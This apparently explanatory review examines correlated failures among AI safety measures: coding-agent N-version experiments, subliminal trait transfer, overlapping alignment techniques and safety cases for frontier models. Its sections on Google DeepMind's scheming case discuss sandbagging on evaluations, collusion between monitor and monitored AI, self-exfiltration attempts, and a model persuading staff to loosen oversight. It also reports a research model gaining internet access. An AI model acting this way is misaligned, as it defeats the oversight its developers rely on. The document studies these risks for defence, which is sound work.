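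They then let groups of programs vote. A single program passed every test 88 per cent of the time on average, and a group of five passed 91 per cent of the time. That gain was 44 per cent of the improvement that independence would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 per cent of the possible improvement. Changing the programming language or the prompt made little difference, so asking one model to answer "creatively" is not a good way to get an independent second version.

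Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less like those of other models and that weaker models resembled each other most, which seems to contradict the 2025 studies. Differences in the tasks or the measures may explain this, since failing the same test is a looser kind of agreement than choosing the same wrong answer. The 12 models, which included GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, were also mostly small or old by late 2026. It is therefore unclear whether joint failures will become a larger or smaller share of all failures as models improve.

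### The missile program again, written by AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile defence experiment by giving the original specification to five coding agents, which are systems that let a language model write, run and correct programs. The agents made 69 attempts, using 23 underlying models and three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed 200 tests then ran on a million random inputs.

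| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Students | AI coding agents |
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Most failures by one program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Joint failures expected | About 126 | About 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The AI agents' programs failed together 3.7 times as often as independence predicts, compared with ten times for the students' programs. The lower ratio doesn't show that the agents were more independent, because about three-quarters of the 115 expected joint failures come from one very poor program, which would have failed alongside the others fairly often by chance. Joint failures were 17 times as frequent as expected among the Python programs alone, and 155 times as frequent among the Pascal programs.

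Most of the overlap came from a single geometric mistake. Two of the conditions involve the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger if the points lie almost in a line. The mistake appeared in programs from different agents and in all three languages.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence so far in favour of N-version programming with coding agents, but the averages exaggerate the benefit. The one poor program accounts for more than half of the 387, and without it the single-program average is about 173.

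The remaining failures are close to what one shared mistake would produce. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, and no group of three failed more than 419 times. If those 18 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs, then 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups would contain at least two of them, and the wrong answer would win the vote. The average would be 131 failures per group, which matches the measured figure. So voting corrected nearly all the failures caused by mistakes that only one program made, but almost none of those caused by the mistake that many programs shared.

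This experiment, like the original, concerns one short program with a single correct answer. Most of a frontier model's work has no reference program and no obvious way to take a vote. The program's specification has also been public for decades, so the models may have seen solutions to it in training.

### A hidden link between models with a common origin

Developers often train one model on text that another has produced. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that this can pass on traits unrelated to the text. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After training on the numbers, a "student" model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Harmful tendencies passed to students in the same way, even after the researchers filtered the data. The effect mostly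 disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

A short calculation shows why the shared origin matters. Suppose both models start with the same parameters, and the teacher then changes by a small amount *a*. Its output on some input changes by about J*a*, where J describes how the output responds to each parameter. A small training step that makes the student imitate this output changes the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJ*a*. To see whether this is towards or away from the teacher, multiply the two changes together:

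*a* · JᵀJ*a* = |J*a*|² ≥ 0.

The result can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input was about. The argument requires both models to have the same J, and therefore the same starting point. It applies only to small changes, but the experiments suggest the effect can survive ordinary training.

If a company builds its main model and a safety filter from the same base model, then trains the filter on the main model's answers, the filter could inherit a flaw from the main model even if the company reads all the training data and finds nothing wrong. Cloud and colleagues did not test a model and filter together, so their results don't show how often this would cause a joint failure. But they do show that an analyst has to ask which base model each system came from, because inspecting the data would not reveal this link.

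### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Alignment techniques are methods of making an AI system behave as its developers intend. None is fully reliable, so developers increasingly plan to use several at once, hoping that one will work where another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses a simple example to show that the benefit depends on whether the techniques fail independently. In the example, ten techniques each fail 10 per cent of the time, and a disaster requires all of them to fail. The chance of disaster is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion, if the failures are independent, but 1 in 10 if the techniques always fail together.

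Intermediate cases are much closer to complete correlation than to independence. If 5 per cent of each technique's failures came from a cause that defeated all ten, the chance of disaster would be 0.1 × 0.05, or 1 in 200. This is 50 million times the chance if the techniques failed independently, and adding another ten techniques with the same weakness would not reduce the 1 in 200 risk.

To see how much techniques might overlap, Dung and Mai compared seven of them. Three are easy to use with current models. They train the model on human ratings, on ratings by another AI, or on labels from a weaker supervisor. The others are debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge; representation engineering, which changes the model's internal activity directly; iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs to train a stronger one; and "Scientist AI", a proposed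 system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. They then asked which of seven conditions could defeat each technique:

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat (of 7) |
|---|---|
| Systems generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | 6 |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 |
| The model learns early in training to fake good behaviour | 4 |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | 4 |
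| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | 4 |
| AI systems collude | 3 |
| Developers will not accept the cost in money or performance | 2 |

The counts leave out three combinations that Dung and Mai rate as unclear. The three easy-to-use techniques share nearly all these weaknesses, so using all three adds less protection than it seems to. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, since only dangerous generalisation would make both fail. Dung and Mai therefore argue that a less reliable technique can be worth more than a more reliable one if it fails under different conditions.

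Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis exploratory. It contains no failure rates, and it counts a condition the same whether it would ruin a technique or only weaken it. Some ratings are doubtful: Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their results table marks it as safe from both. The comparison is useful as a first list of common causes to investigate, but it can't be used to calculate a β.

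### Components that affect each other

The programming experiments ran each program separately and compared the failures. This can reveal common causes but not cascading failures, and ISO 26262's definition of independence rules out both. AI agents in a team read each other's messages, so one agent's mistake could reach another as an ordinary input.

Collusion, one of the seven conditions Dung and Mai consider, would be another link of this kind. An AI assigned to monitor a second AI might cooperate with it instead. Debate relies on two AIs exposing each other's errors, so it would fail if they agreed to mislead the judge.

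A developer who tested such systems one at a time would miss all of this, and could wrongly conclude that they almost never fail together. Partitions would not help either, because the agents need to exchange messages to do their work.

People who work with an AI can lose their independence from it. Ghanem cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Ghanem attributes this to people reading the assistant's output and adopting its assumptions.

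Redundant agents can also make each other less reliable without any of them making a mistake first. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., November 2026) compared single agents with teams on software and consulting tasks. The teams often acted less safely. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, also seen in groups of people. Each agent checked less and was more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on.

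Even without a common cause of failure, adding a second checker can make a system less safe if each checker is less careful because the other is there. Suppose a single checker misses 10 per cent of dangerous outputs. Two independent checkers with that miss rate would let through 1 per cent. But if each is less careful and misses 40 per cent, together they would let through 16 per cent, which is more than the single checker, even if their misses are completely independent. An engineer who had measured the miss rate only on checkers working alone could not predict this.

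Better procedures can prevent some of this. Buçinca and colleagues found that people rely less on an AI if they have to form their own judgement before seeing its answer. But all these findings are about people, so they don't show whether an AI checker becomes less careful when it has a partner, and they give no joint failure rate for a model and its monitor.

### Measuring independence directly

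Standards for checking software usually treat two parties as independent if they have separate staff, management and budgets. Ghanem argues that this is no longer enough when both parties use AI. Two companies can meet the standard while using the same model, or different models that learned from the same public code. In July 2026 Ghanem proposed measuring the independence of each pair of AI systems that build, defend or test software.

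The measure for a builder and a checker is the coincident-failure ratio:

ρ = (rate at which flaws get past both) / (builder's flaw rate × checker's miss rate on other flaws).

Suppose the builder puts a flaw in 5 per cent of its programs, and the checker misses 10 per cent of flaws from unrelated sources. If their failures were independent, 0.5 per cent of programs would contain a flaw that the checker misses. If the true figure is 1.5 per cent, the checker misses 30 per cent of this builder's flaws, and ρ is 3. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. Littlewood and Miller showed that a ratio below 1, which is better than independence, is also possible.

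Ghanem recommends measuring a separate ratio for each kind of flaw and repeating the measurements whenever either model changes. The experiment would compare pairs from the same model family, pairs from different companies, and pairs in which the checker is a conventional rule-based tool. Human reviewers need to be measured in the same way.

Ghanem hypothesizes that AI builders, defenders and testers fail together, but nobody has yet run the full experiment. The measure, ρ, has two weaknesses. First, if the builder's flaws are subtler than the others, every checker will miss more of them, and ρ will exceed 1 even if the builder and checker have nothing in common. Testing several unrelated checkers on the same flaws would help show whether subtlety or a shared weakness explains the result. Second, the test has to use known flaws, so it can't detect a weakness that the builder, the checker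 and the people who designed the test all share. Two lines of evidence from a single test method have the same problem.

A ratio near 1 in a test also doesn't establish that joint failures are very rare in use, because showing that takes a large number of trials. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that to be 99 per cent confident that a system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, engineers need about 4,600 consecutive demands without a failure. By the same arithmetic, they would need about 920,000 to support the five-in-a-million figure from the beta-factor example, and 460 million to support the 1 in 100 million expected if the components were independent.

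A company with millions of users could collect that many conversations, but the calculation holds only if the trials resemble the demands that matter and somebody recognises every failure. If the requirement is to refuse workable instructions for a biological weapon, the relevant demands are determined attempts to get them, and ordinary conversations provide very little evidence of how often those attempts would succeed.

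## Can a frontier model's safety case be used as a module in another?

Customers cannot yet use a frontier model's safety case as a module in their own. In the one published trial, researchers acting as a robotics company tried to build on Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro but eventually dropped it. The case depended on how Google DeepMind supervises the model, and customers get the model without that supervision.

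### How developers divide their arguments

In an early proposal, *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) replace the general claim that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe with specific claims, such as that the model's parameters will never leave the developer's servers. They then divide the system into subsystems, for example one AI agent and the program that monitors its outputs. They ask whether each subsystem could cause an unacceptable outcome alone, and then whether several could cause one together.

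Subsystems can affect one another's risk even if they never communicate, because the developer reacts to what each one does. Suppose that an agent's attempt to copy itself off the servers has a 1 per cent chance of success and a 49 per cent chance of detection, and otherwise fails unnoticed. If the developer shuts down every agent after the first detection, the chance that an attempt succeeds before then is at most 0.01/(0.01 + 0.49), or 2 per cent, however many attempts there are. Clymer and colleagues warn that the formula assumes attempts are independent, but an agent might learn from an unnoticed failure. Many agents acting at once would also leave the developer no time to react. A developer can't easily test such combinations, for example a thousand agents coordinating to take over a company.

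Clymer and colleagues also distinguish between types of argument. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. In a control argument, it claims that the model could not do so given the safeguards in place. A customer could reuse an inability argument anywhere, but a control argument holds only where the customer has equivalent safeguards.

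*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable pieces of argument. A template sets out the claims, reasoning and evidence that a case needs, and smaller patterns deal with recurring problems, such as how to judge a system when there are no agreed correct answers. In that situation, the developer might argue that the system is no riskier than the people or software it replaces. Reusing a pattern saves drafting, but each developer still has to supply its own evidence, so findings about one model don't carry over to another company's case.

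OpenAI divides its safeguards by stage. During research, it confines models to sandboxes (isolated computing environments). When staff start to use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely, and when outsiders get access, it adds protection against large-scale misuse. OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage (*Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). Its earlier *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applied mainly to models already in use outside the company.

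In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI had also called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

All these documents support OpenAI's decisions about its own models, but a customer needs an argument that still holds after the model moves to another company.

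### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's intentions. The company did not try to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro had good goals. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm inside the company even if its goals were bad, for two reasons:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. Situational awareness means knowing facts about itself and its deployment, and being able to use them.
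- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

Google DeepMind supported the first claim by comparing the model with human employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under equally good oversight would need to be as skilled as those people at hiding what it does.

For the second claim, Google DeepMind used proxy tasks, artificial tests that stand in for the dangerous behaviour. Five tested stealth, for example by checking whether the model could cover its tracks or get forbidden content past a monitoring program. Eleven tested situational awareness, mostly with tasks that the model could complete only by noticing that it had to change a configuration file. The company concluded from the results that the model lacked both abilities.

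If harm requires both abilities, the absence of either prevents it, just as an airbag won't inflate if either of its circuits is open.

### What the external reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people examined the case for about a day a week over three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method in which a case is complete only when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then modelled the system, worked out ways it could cause harm, searched for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument), weighed the evidence and wrote arguments against the conclusion. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft.

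The reviewers had trouble establishing what the case covered. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers assumed it meant a loss of more than $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" could mean deployment within Google DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the company had used the case to approve the model or had published it as research. If it was research, some of the criticism is harsh, because the reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision. They praised the case as unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

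To judge how rigorous the case needed to be, the reviewers used the three ratings that determine an ASIL. They rated severity high, and exposure could be high too, because Google might use the model in work on products with billions of users. Controllability was uncertain, since scheming is covert by definition. They concluded that the case was highly critical but did not assign a letter. On the car scale, the top ratings for severity and exposure add up to 7, so controllability would decide between ASIL B, C and D. A letter would mean little for a frontier model, because the scale concerns injuries in particular driving situations. But a car or aircraft system with a similar profile would need a formal hazard analysis and numerical risk targets, and Google DeepMind had published three informal threat models and no targets.

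The comparison with employees was a weak point. Google DeepMind had labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. They also gave two counterexamples in which nobody needed exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

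The counterexamples don't refute the whole argument. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and both events were accidents, whereas Google DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate sabotage. But the CrowdStrike outage shows that a single change can do severe harm once it gets past ordinary checks. A scheming model might only need to be stealthy enough to get one such change accepted, perhaps by making it look like a mistake.

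The reviewers list 20 defeaters, half of which Google DeepMind had already acknowledged. The most important are:

- An AI agent may need less stealth than a person, because it works faster, produces more than people can check and has more opportunities to do harm.
- A model with situational awareness but little stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight.
- The model's surroundings can supply an ability that it lacks. For example, its instructions may include details of the company's network, and the software that runs it may link harmless-looking actions into a harmful sequence.
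- The model may have done badly on the tests deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

The reviewers' model of the system has 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. Google DeepMind mainly tested one of them, the language model.

The reviewers also thought the tests supplied less evidence than their number suggests. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness were versions of the same task with the configuration file, so they counted about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave the claim meaningful support, and two others counted slightly against it, including one in which models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without being detected. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on these tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the two abilities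 in real use. They declined to put numbers on these judgements because the pieces of evidence overlap and the estimates would be highly subjective.

### A robot maker tries to reuse the case

In August 2026 a team that included two of the reviewers reported what happened when they treated the case as a component case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, invented a company called RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in car factories and biology laboratories. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots. It already has a safety case for code written by people, so it needs to deal only with the new risks from the agent. Google DeepMind's case did not match what RobotCorp needed:

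| | Google DeepMind's case | RobotCorp's need |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Internal work at Google or Google DeepMind | Writing code for robots that work beside people |
| Oversight | Google DeepMind's own | RobotCorp's own |
| Harm to prevent | "Severe harm", taken to mean losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths | Losses above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty |
| Object of the claim | Mainly the language model | The model with its supporting software and permissions |

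The difference in oversight matters most. Google DeepMind based its estimate of how stealthy a model would need to be on the quality of the oversight it would have to evade. If RobotCorp checks code less thoroughly, a much less stealthy model could get harmful code through, and a test result below "top human level" would no longer be reassuring. Barrett and colleagues therefore argue that Google DeepMind's inability case was really a control case.

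The harm threshold would have been a problem even with identical oversight. RobotCorp's financial limit was $10 million, and evidence that a model couldn't cause a $1 billion disaster didn't rule out a robot crushing one worker. The third obstacle was that many of the listed defeaters were unresolved. RobotCorp couldn't resolve them itself because it hadn't designed the tests or seen how Google DeepMind's oversight worked internally.

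The trial was a role-played exercise that four people carried out over 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and the developer of the method they used. They mainly wanted to find out how to check whether a decision-maker understands a safety case. Newer models have superseded Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind had not offered its case to customers, and two of the authors had already criticised the case in their review. The trial therefore can't show how often such reuse would fail. However, the mismatches in oversight and harm threshold come from the wording of the case, so other customers would face them too.

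### Two claims that rest on one kind of test

One open defeater that Barrett and colleagues rate as highly severe is that the claims about stealth and situational awareness both rely on the same method, proxy testing, so a single flaw could undermine both. The findings that the model lacks each ability seem to reinforce each other because, if harm requires both abilities, the model can be dangerous only if both sets of tests were wrong.

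Suppose that each of the two sets of tests would miss an ability 10 per cent of the time, and that half of those misses happen because the model recognises a test and sandbags. Sandbagging would affect both sets at once, so the beta factor would be 50 per cent. Adding the second set would then cut the chance of missing the ability from 10 per cent to only about 5 per cent. If the misses were independent, the chance would fall to 1 per cent.

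Sandbagging is only one possible shared cause. Both sets mainly tested the model alone, so both could miss abilities that memory and tools would add. The same developer also designed the tasks and chose the pass marks. More tests of the same kind would not remove any of these shared causes. The reasoning is also partly circular. A model needs some situational awareness to recognise a test and sandbag, so a developer who takes a negative result at face value is already assuming part of what the test should establish.

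A different kind of evidence would help more. For example, the developer could train the model on good solutions to the test tasks and see whether it still fails. Clymer and colleagues described this in 2024 as the gold standard for inability arguments, because persistent failure after such training is hard to explain as sandbagging. The developer could also look for signs of situational awareness in the model's internal activity. The reviewers criticised Google DeepMind for not probing the model's internal states or using techniques to bring out hidden abilities. A wrong definition of situational awareness could still make the results of all these methods misleading, but sandbagging would be less likely to defeat them all.

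### Rebuilding the company's case

RobotCorp's team kept Google DeepMind's argument in their draft only as extra support, and expect to delete it. They limited the agent to product development and widened the system under assessment to include code review and the robots themselves. Their new top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. They divided this allowance by cause:

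| Cause of harm | Allowance | Where the argument is |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | A separate safety case, outside the trial |
| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | A separate safety case, outside the trial |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | The draft case |

The three allowances add up to 1 in 10,000, provided that every route to harm belongs to exactly one row. The team had a rule for routes with several causes but had not tested it. The allowance for scheming has to cover both harmful product code and direct action against RobotCorp's own systems, but the draft assigns the whole 1 in 40,000 to product code and gives no figure for direct action.

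For product code, the team rely on physical protection and code review. The robot has hard limits on its movements and an independent safety monitor, neither of which the agent's code can override. For the review, the team assume that the agent writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, has read the whole codebase and can spread an attack over several changes. They therefore chose controls that don't require a person to outwit it:

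- Every change must correspond to an approved requirement.
- Several different automated tools check each change, on systems that the agent cannot alter.
- The company analyses the agent's changes together, to find attacks that no single change reveals.
- Two people review each safety-relevant change, initially without seeing the agent's explanation of it.
- If the company confirms that the agent is scheming, it suspends the agent and withdraws its code for checking.

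These controls have to fail independently of one another, and the team list doubt about this as an unresolved, highly severe defeater. They plan to measure whether the automated tools miss the same faults. A tool the agent helped build will not count towards the required variety, because it could share blind spots with the other tools.

None of this yet shows that the agent would be safe to use. The team have not yet gathered the evidence for the code review controls or decided what proportion of harmful changes the controls must catch. They therefore changed the decision as well as the case, so the head of product development now has to decide whether to pay for the controls and the evidence, and would consider deployment later. Information is missing for that decision too, because nobody compared the cost of the controls with the time the agent would save.

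### What customers need from developers

Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply component safety cases, as chip makers do for a Safety Element out of Context. They ask for:

- the conditions under which each claim holds, and what the customer must do to meet them
- an analysis of how the model can fail or come under attack, and how reliable it is
- the results of capability tests, in a form that helps customers decide how capable an adversary their controls must withstand, with each result tied to an identified version of the model.

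The first request is the easiest to meet. Google DeepMind could have listed the oversight that its argument assumes, and RobotCorp would have seen the mismatch immediately. The analysis of failures is harder because an AI developer, unlike a chip maker, has no written design to work through. Even a good list of the model's own failures would not cover harm that arises only when the model is combined with the customer's system. This is Leveson's general objection to reasoning from components.

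Test results are useful only while the model stays the same. Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers may update a model without the customer's control, so the system in use may no longer be the one the customer assessed. RobotCorp's draft therefore ties its claim to a particular model version, set of permissions and supporting software. If any of these changes, the agent may only propose code until the company has repeated its checks. This works only if the supplier announces every update or lets customers stay on a fixed version.

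An inability case that rests on no assumptions about oversight would help customers most, but Barrett and colleagues expect such cases to become unworkable for the most capable models. They cite a 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face in which an OpenAI agent showed stealth and situational awareness. Customers could also rely on a convincing argument that a model is aligned and would not cause harm in any setting, but Barrett and colleagues know of none. Each customer must therefore design its own controls and prove that they work, which they describe as a major structural problem for a technology with millions of deployers.

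### Should each stage of development have its own case?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to splitting a safety case by stage of development. Hilton and colleagues had proposed separate components such as a "pretraining safety case", which would cover the first stage of training, when a model learns from a very large body of text. Decisions at different stages affect one another, so Feakins and colleagues argue that separate cases would make the whole system harder to evaluate. They compare frontier AI with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions that engineers make throughout development, so tests before release supply only part of the argument for safety.

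The best reason for splitting a safety case is that developers have to make decisions at each stage. They must decide whether to continue training before they know everything about how people will use the model, and training can itself be dangerous. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. A safety case written for release would have come too late to help with that decision. Splitting can also save work, since a company that changes only how it monitors a released model should not have to rewrite its argument about the training data.

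The disagreement is only about cases that stand alone, because Feakins and colleagues accept stages as branches of a single argument in their GSN example. The example starts from two hazardous events. One concerns a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other is deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's goals. Under each event, they divide the controls into development, deployment and post-deployment.

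A stand-alone case could miss risks that arise when the model is built into a product. Suppose a developer removes material about dangerous viruses from the training data and shows that the model knows little about them. A product team later connects the model to a search engine. The claim about the model's knowledge is still true, but it no longer shows that the product can't help someone make a weapon. If the pretraining module lists "no access to outside information" as a condition, the product team might notice the conflict.

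Someone still has to be responsible for comparing the two, as when an aircraft manufacturer installs a computing module that regulators have already accepted. OpenAI's reviews between stages could serve the same purpose if reviewers recheck the conditions behind earlier claims as well as the safeguards for the next stage.

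## Do trained networks contain parts that could count as safety elements?

Researchers have not yet shown that any part of a frontier model could count as a safety element. They can describe what many individual neurons do, and in very small networks they can prove which parts are enough to produce a given output. But the parts of a language model all work through one shared internal state, and researchers may know what a part does without being able to separate it from the rest.

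### Four tests for a part

The car and aircraft standards do not define when part of a trained network counts as an element. Their rules suggest four tests, though this is an interpretation and no standard states them. The last column of the table applies each test to a model's store of knowledge about dangerous viruses, which a developer hopes to remove so that the model can't help someone make a weapon.

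| Test | Engineering rule behind it | What it requires of the virus store |
|---|---|---|
| Complete: someone has identified the whole part, and nothing unexplained does the same job | Each element must meet the shared requirement by itself | Once the store is gone, no other part supplies the knowledge |
| Describable: engineers can state its inputs and outputs | A module declares an interface, so that others can check their assumptions against it | The developer can say what activates the store and what it passes on |
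| Contained: it cannot disturb other parts except through those outputs | Elements that share a computer need freedom from interference | Removing the store does not weaken the model's habit of refusing |
| Persistent: its role stays the same across inputs and further training | A safety claim holds only under the conditions its author assumed | The store is still the only source of the knowledge when a prompt is unusual, or after an update |

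The first test is strict because partial removal may achieve very little. If a developer removes 95 per cent of the knowledge, the remaining 5 per cent may include the one step that an attacker was missing. The guidance software that Ariane 5 inherited from Ariane 4 failed the fourth test because it relied on a limit that held only for Ariane 4.

A developer could assign a safety requirement to a part that passed all four tests. To give that part a lower ASIL, the developer would also have to show that it fails independently of the element that shares the requirement.

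### One memory for every layer

Most frontier models are transformers, which handle text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list, calculates something from it, and adds the result back. If *h* is the list before a layer and *f* is the layer's calculation, then

new *h* = *h* + *f*(*h*).

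Many of the calculations take place in neurons. A neuron turns what it reads into a single number, its activation *a*. It then multiplies *a* by a fixed list of numbers *w* and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). If a later neuron reads the stream by multiplying it, entry by entry, by its own list *r* and adding up the products, the earlier neuron contributes *a* × (*r* · *w*) to that sum. When *r* · *w* is zero, the earlier neuron has no direct effect on the later one.

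The stream doesn't have enough room to keep every pair of parts apart in this way. A list of two numbers has room for only two directions at right angles. If three parts share it, their directions can be spread at most 120 degrees apart, and *r* · *w* is then −0.5 for each pair (taking *r* and *w* to have length 1). When one part writes a value of 1, the parts that read the other two directions each receive −0.5, although the value is unrelated to them. Training can make the readers insensitive to weak signals, but an unusually strong one may still get through.

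Real residual streams have thousands of numbers but carry far more concepts than that. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) use a one-layer transformer to study the connections that result. They call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Parts that never act together on ordinary text can still have a strong connection. Anthropic's researchers had already found many connections in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, that went unused across millions of tokens. A safety engineer would treat such a connection like a stray wire between two circuits. It does no harm until some input activates both parts at once, and testing may not have covered that input.

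The layers of a standard transformer share the residual stream much as programs share a computer's memory without partitions. No equivalent of the hardware checks that enforce partitions exists, so any layer can write anywhere in the stream and every later layer can read the result. A layer can only add to the stream, but it can cancel an earlier contribution by adding the opposite value. Most transformers also rescale the stream before each layer reads it, so one very large value shrinks all the others.

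A transformer has what Rushby calls partitioning in time, though it lacks partitioning in space. Its layers run in a fixed order and do a set amount of work for each token, so a faulty part can't hold up the others the way a program stuck in a loop could.

An interface is useful in a safety argument because it limits what can pass through it. Everything passes through the residual stream, but every part can write to it without restriction, so treating it as the interface does not help an engineer rule out interference.

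### What individual neurons do

For years, most researchers who study the insides of networks considered single neurons too confusing to analyse. One neuron in an early image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the activity using a larger set of cleaner features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the original neurons describe the activity just as sparsely, so the second network may be unnecessary.

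In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to establish the older view, argued that it was wrong. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B. When each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately, about 90 per cent have one main function, another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things has often just broadened its function during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

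As Cammarata acknowledges, the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. Other researchers were sceptical. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' workings.

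The figures of 90 per cent and 0.01 per cent seem impossible to reconcile, probably because they measure different things. A mechanic may be able to name nearly every component under a car's bonnet and still be unable to predict what the car will do when two of them fail. The second test requires something closer to a list of components, while the first and third require an account of how the components work together.

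Goodfire followed the essay with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many "expert" groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations each time the model ran raised its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron examined. Using only that description, another model could tell text that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

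These are good results for the second test, because they tie a description to predictions that could have been wrong. They are weaker evidence for the first, because the description misses about a quarter of the recoverable effect and an average over ordinary text barely reflects rare abilities. If one token in a million depended on knowledge of dangerous viruses, and switching off the weak activations made the loss on those tokens ten times as high, the average loss would rise by about 0.0009 per cent, which nobody would notice. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a second, rare role connected with tornadoes. A rare role like that could matter a great deal if the neuron were part of a safety mechanism.

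The number of neurons involved is also very large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a forum post by inneratom-ai (2026), applies the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons. The post also notes that the Goodfire test left one always-active group of neurons untouched. Counting that group, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, compared with 7.8 per cent of the expert neurons.

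*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) shows why a neuron that is easy to describe may still be hard to separate from other neurons. Shone and Dunlap study both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of the sampled cases or fewer. However, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still read how the model recalls it.

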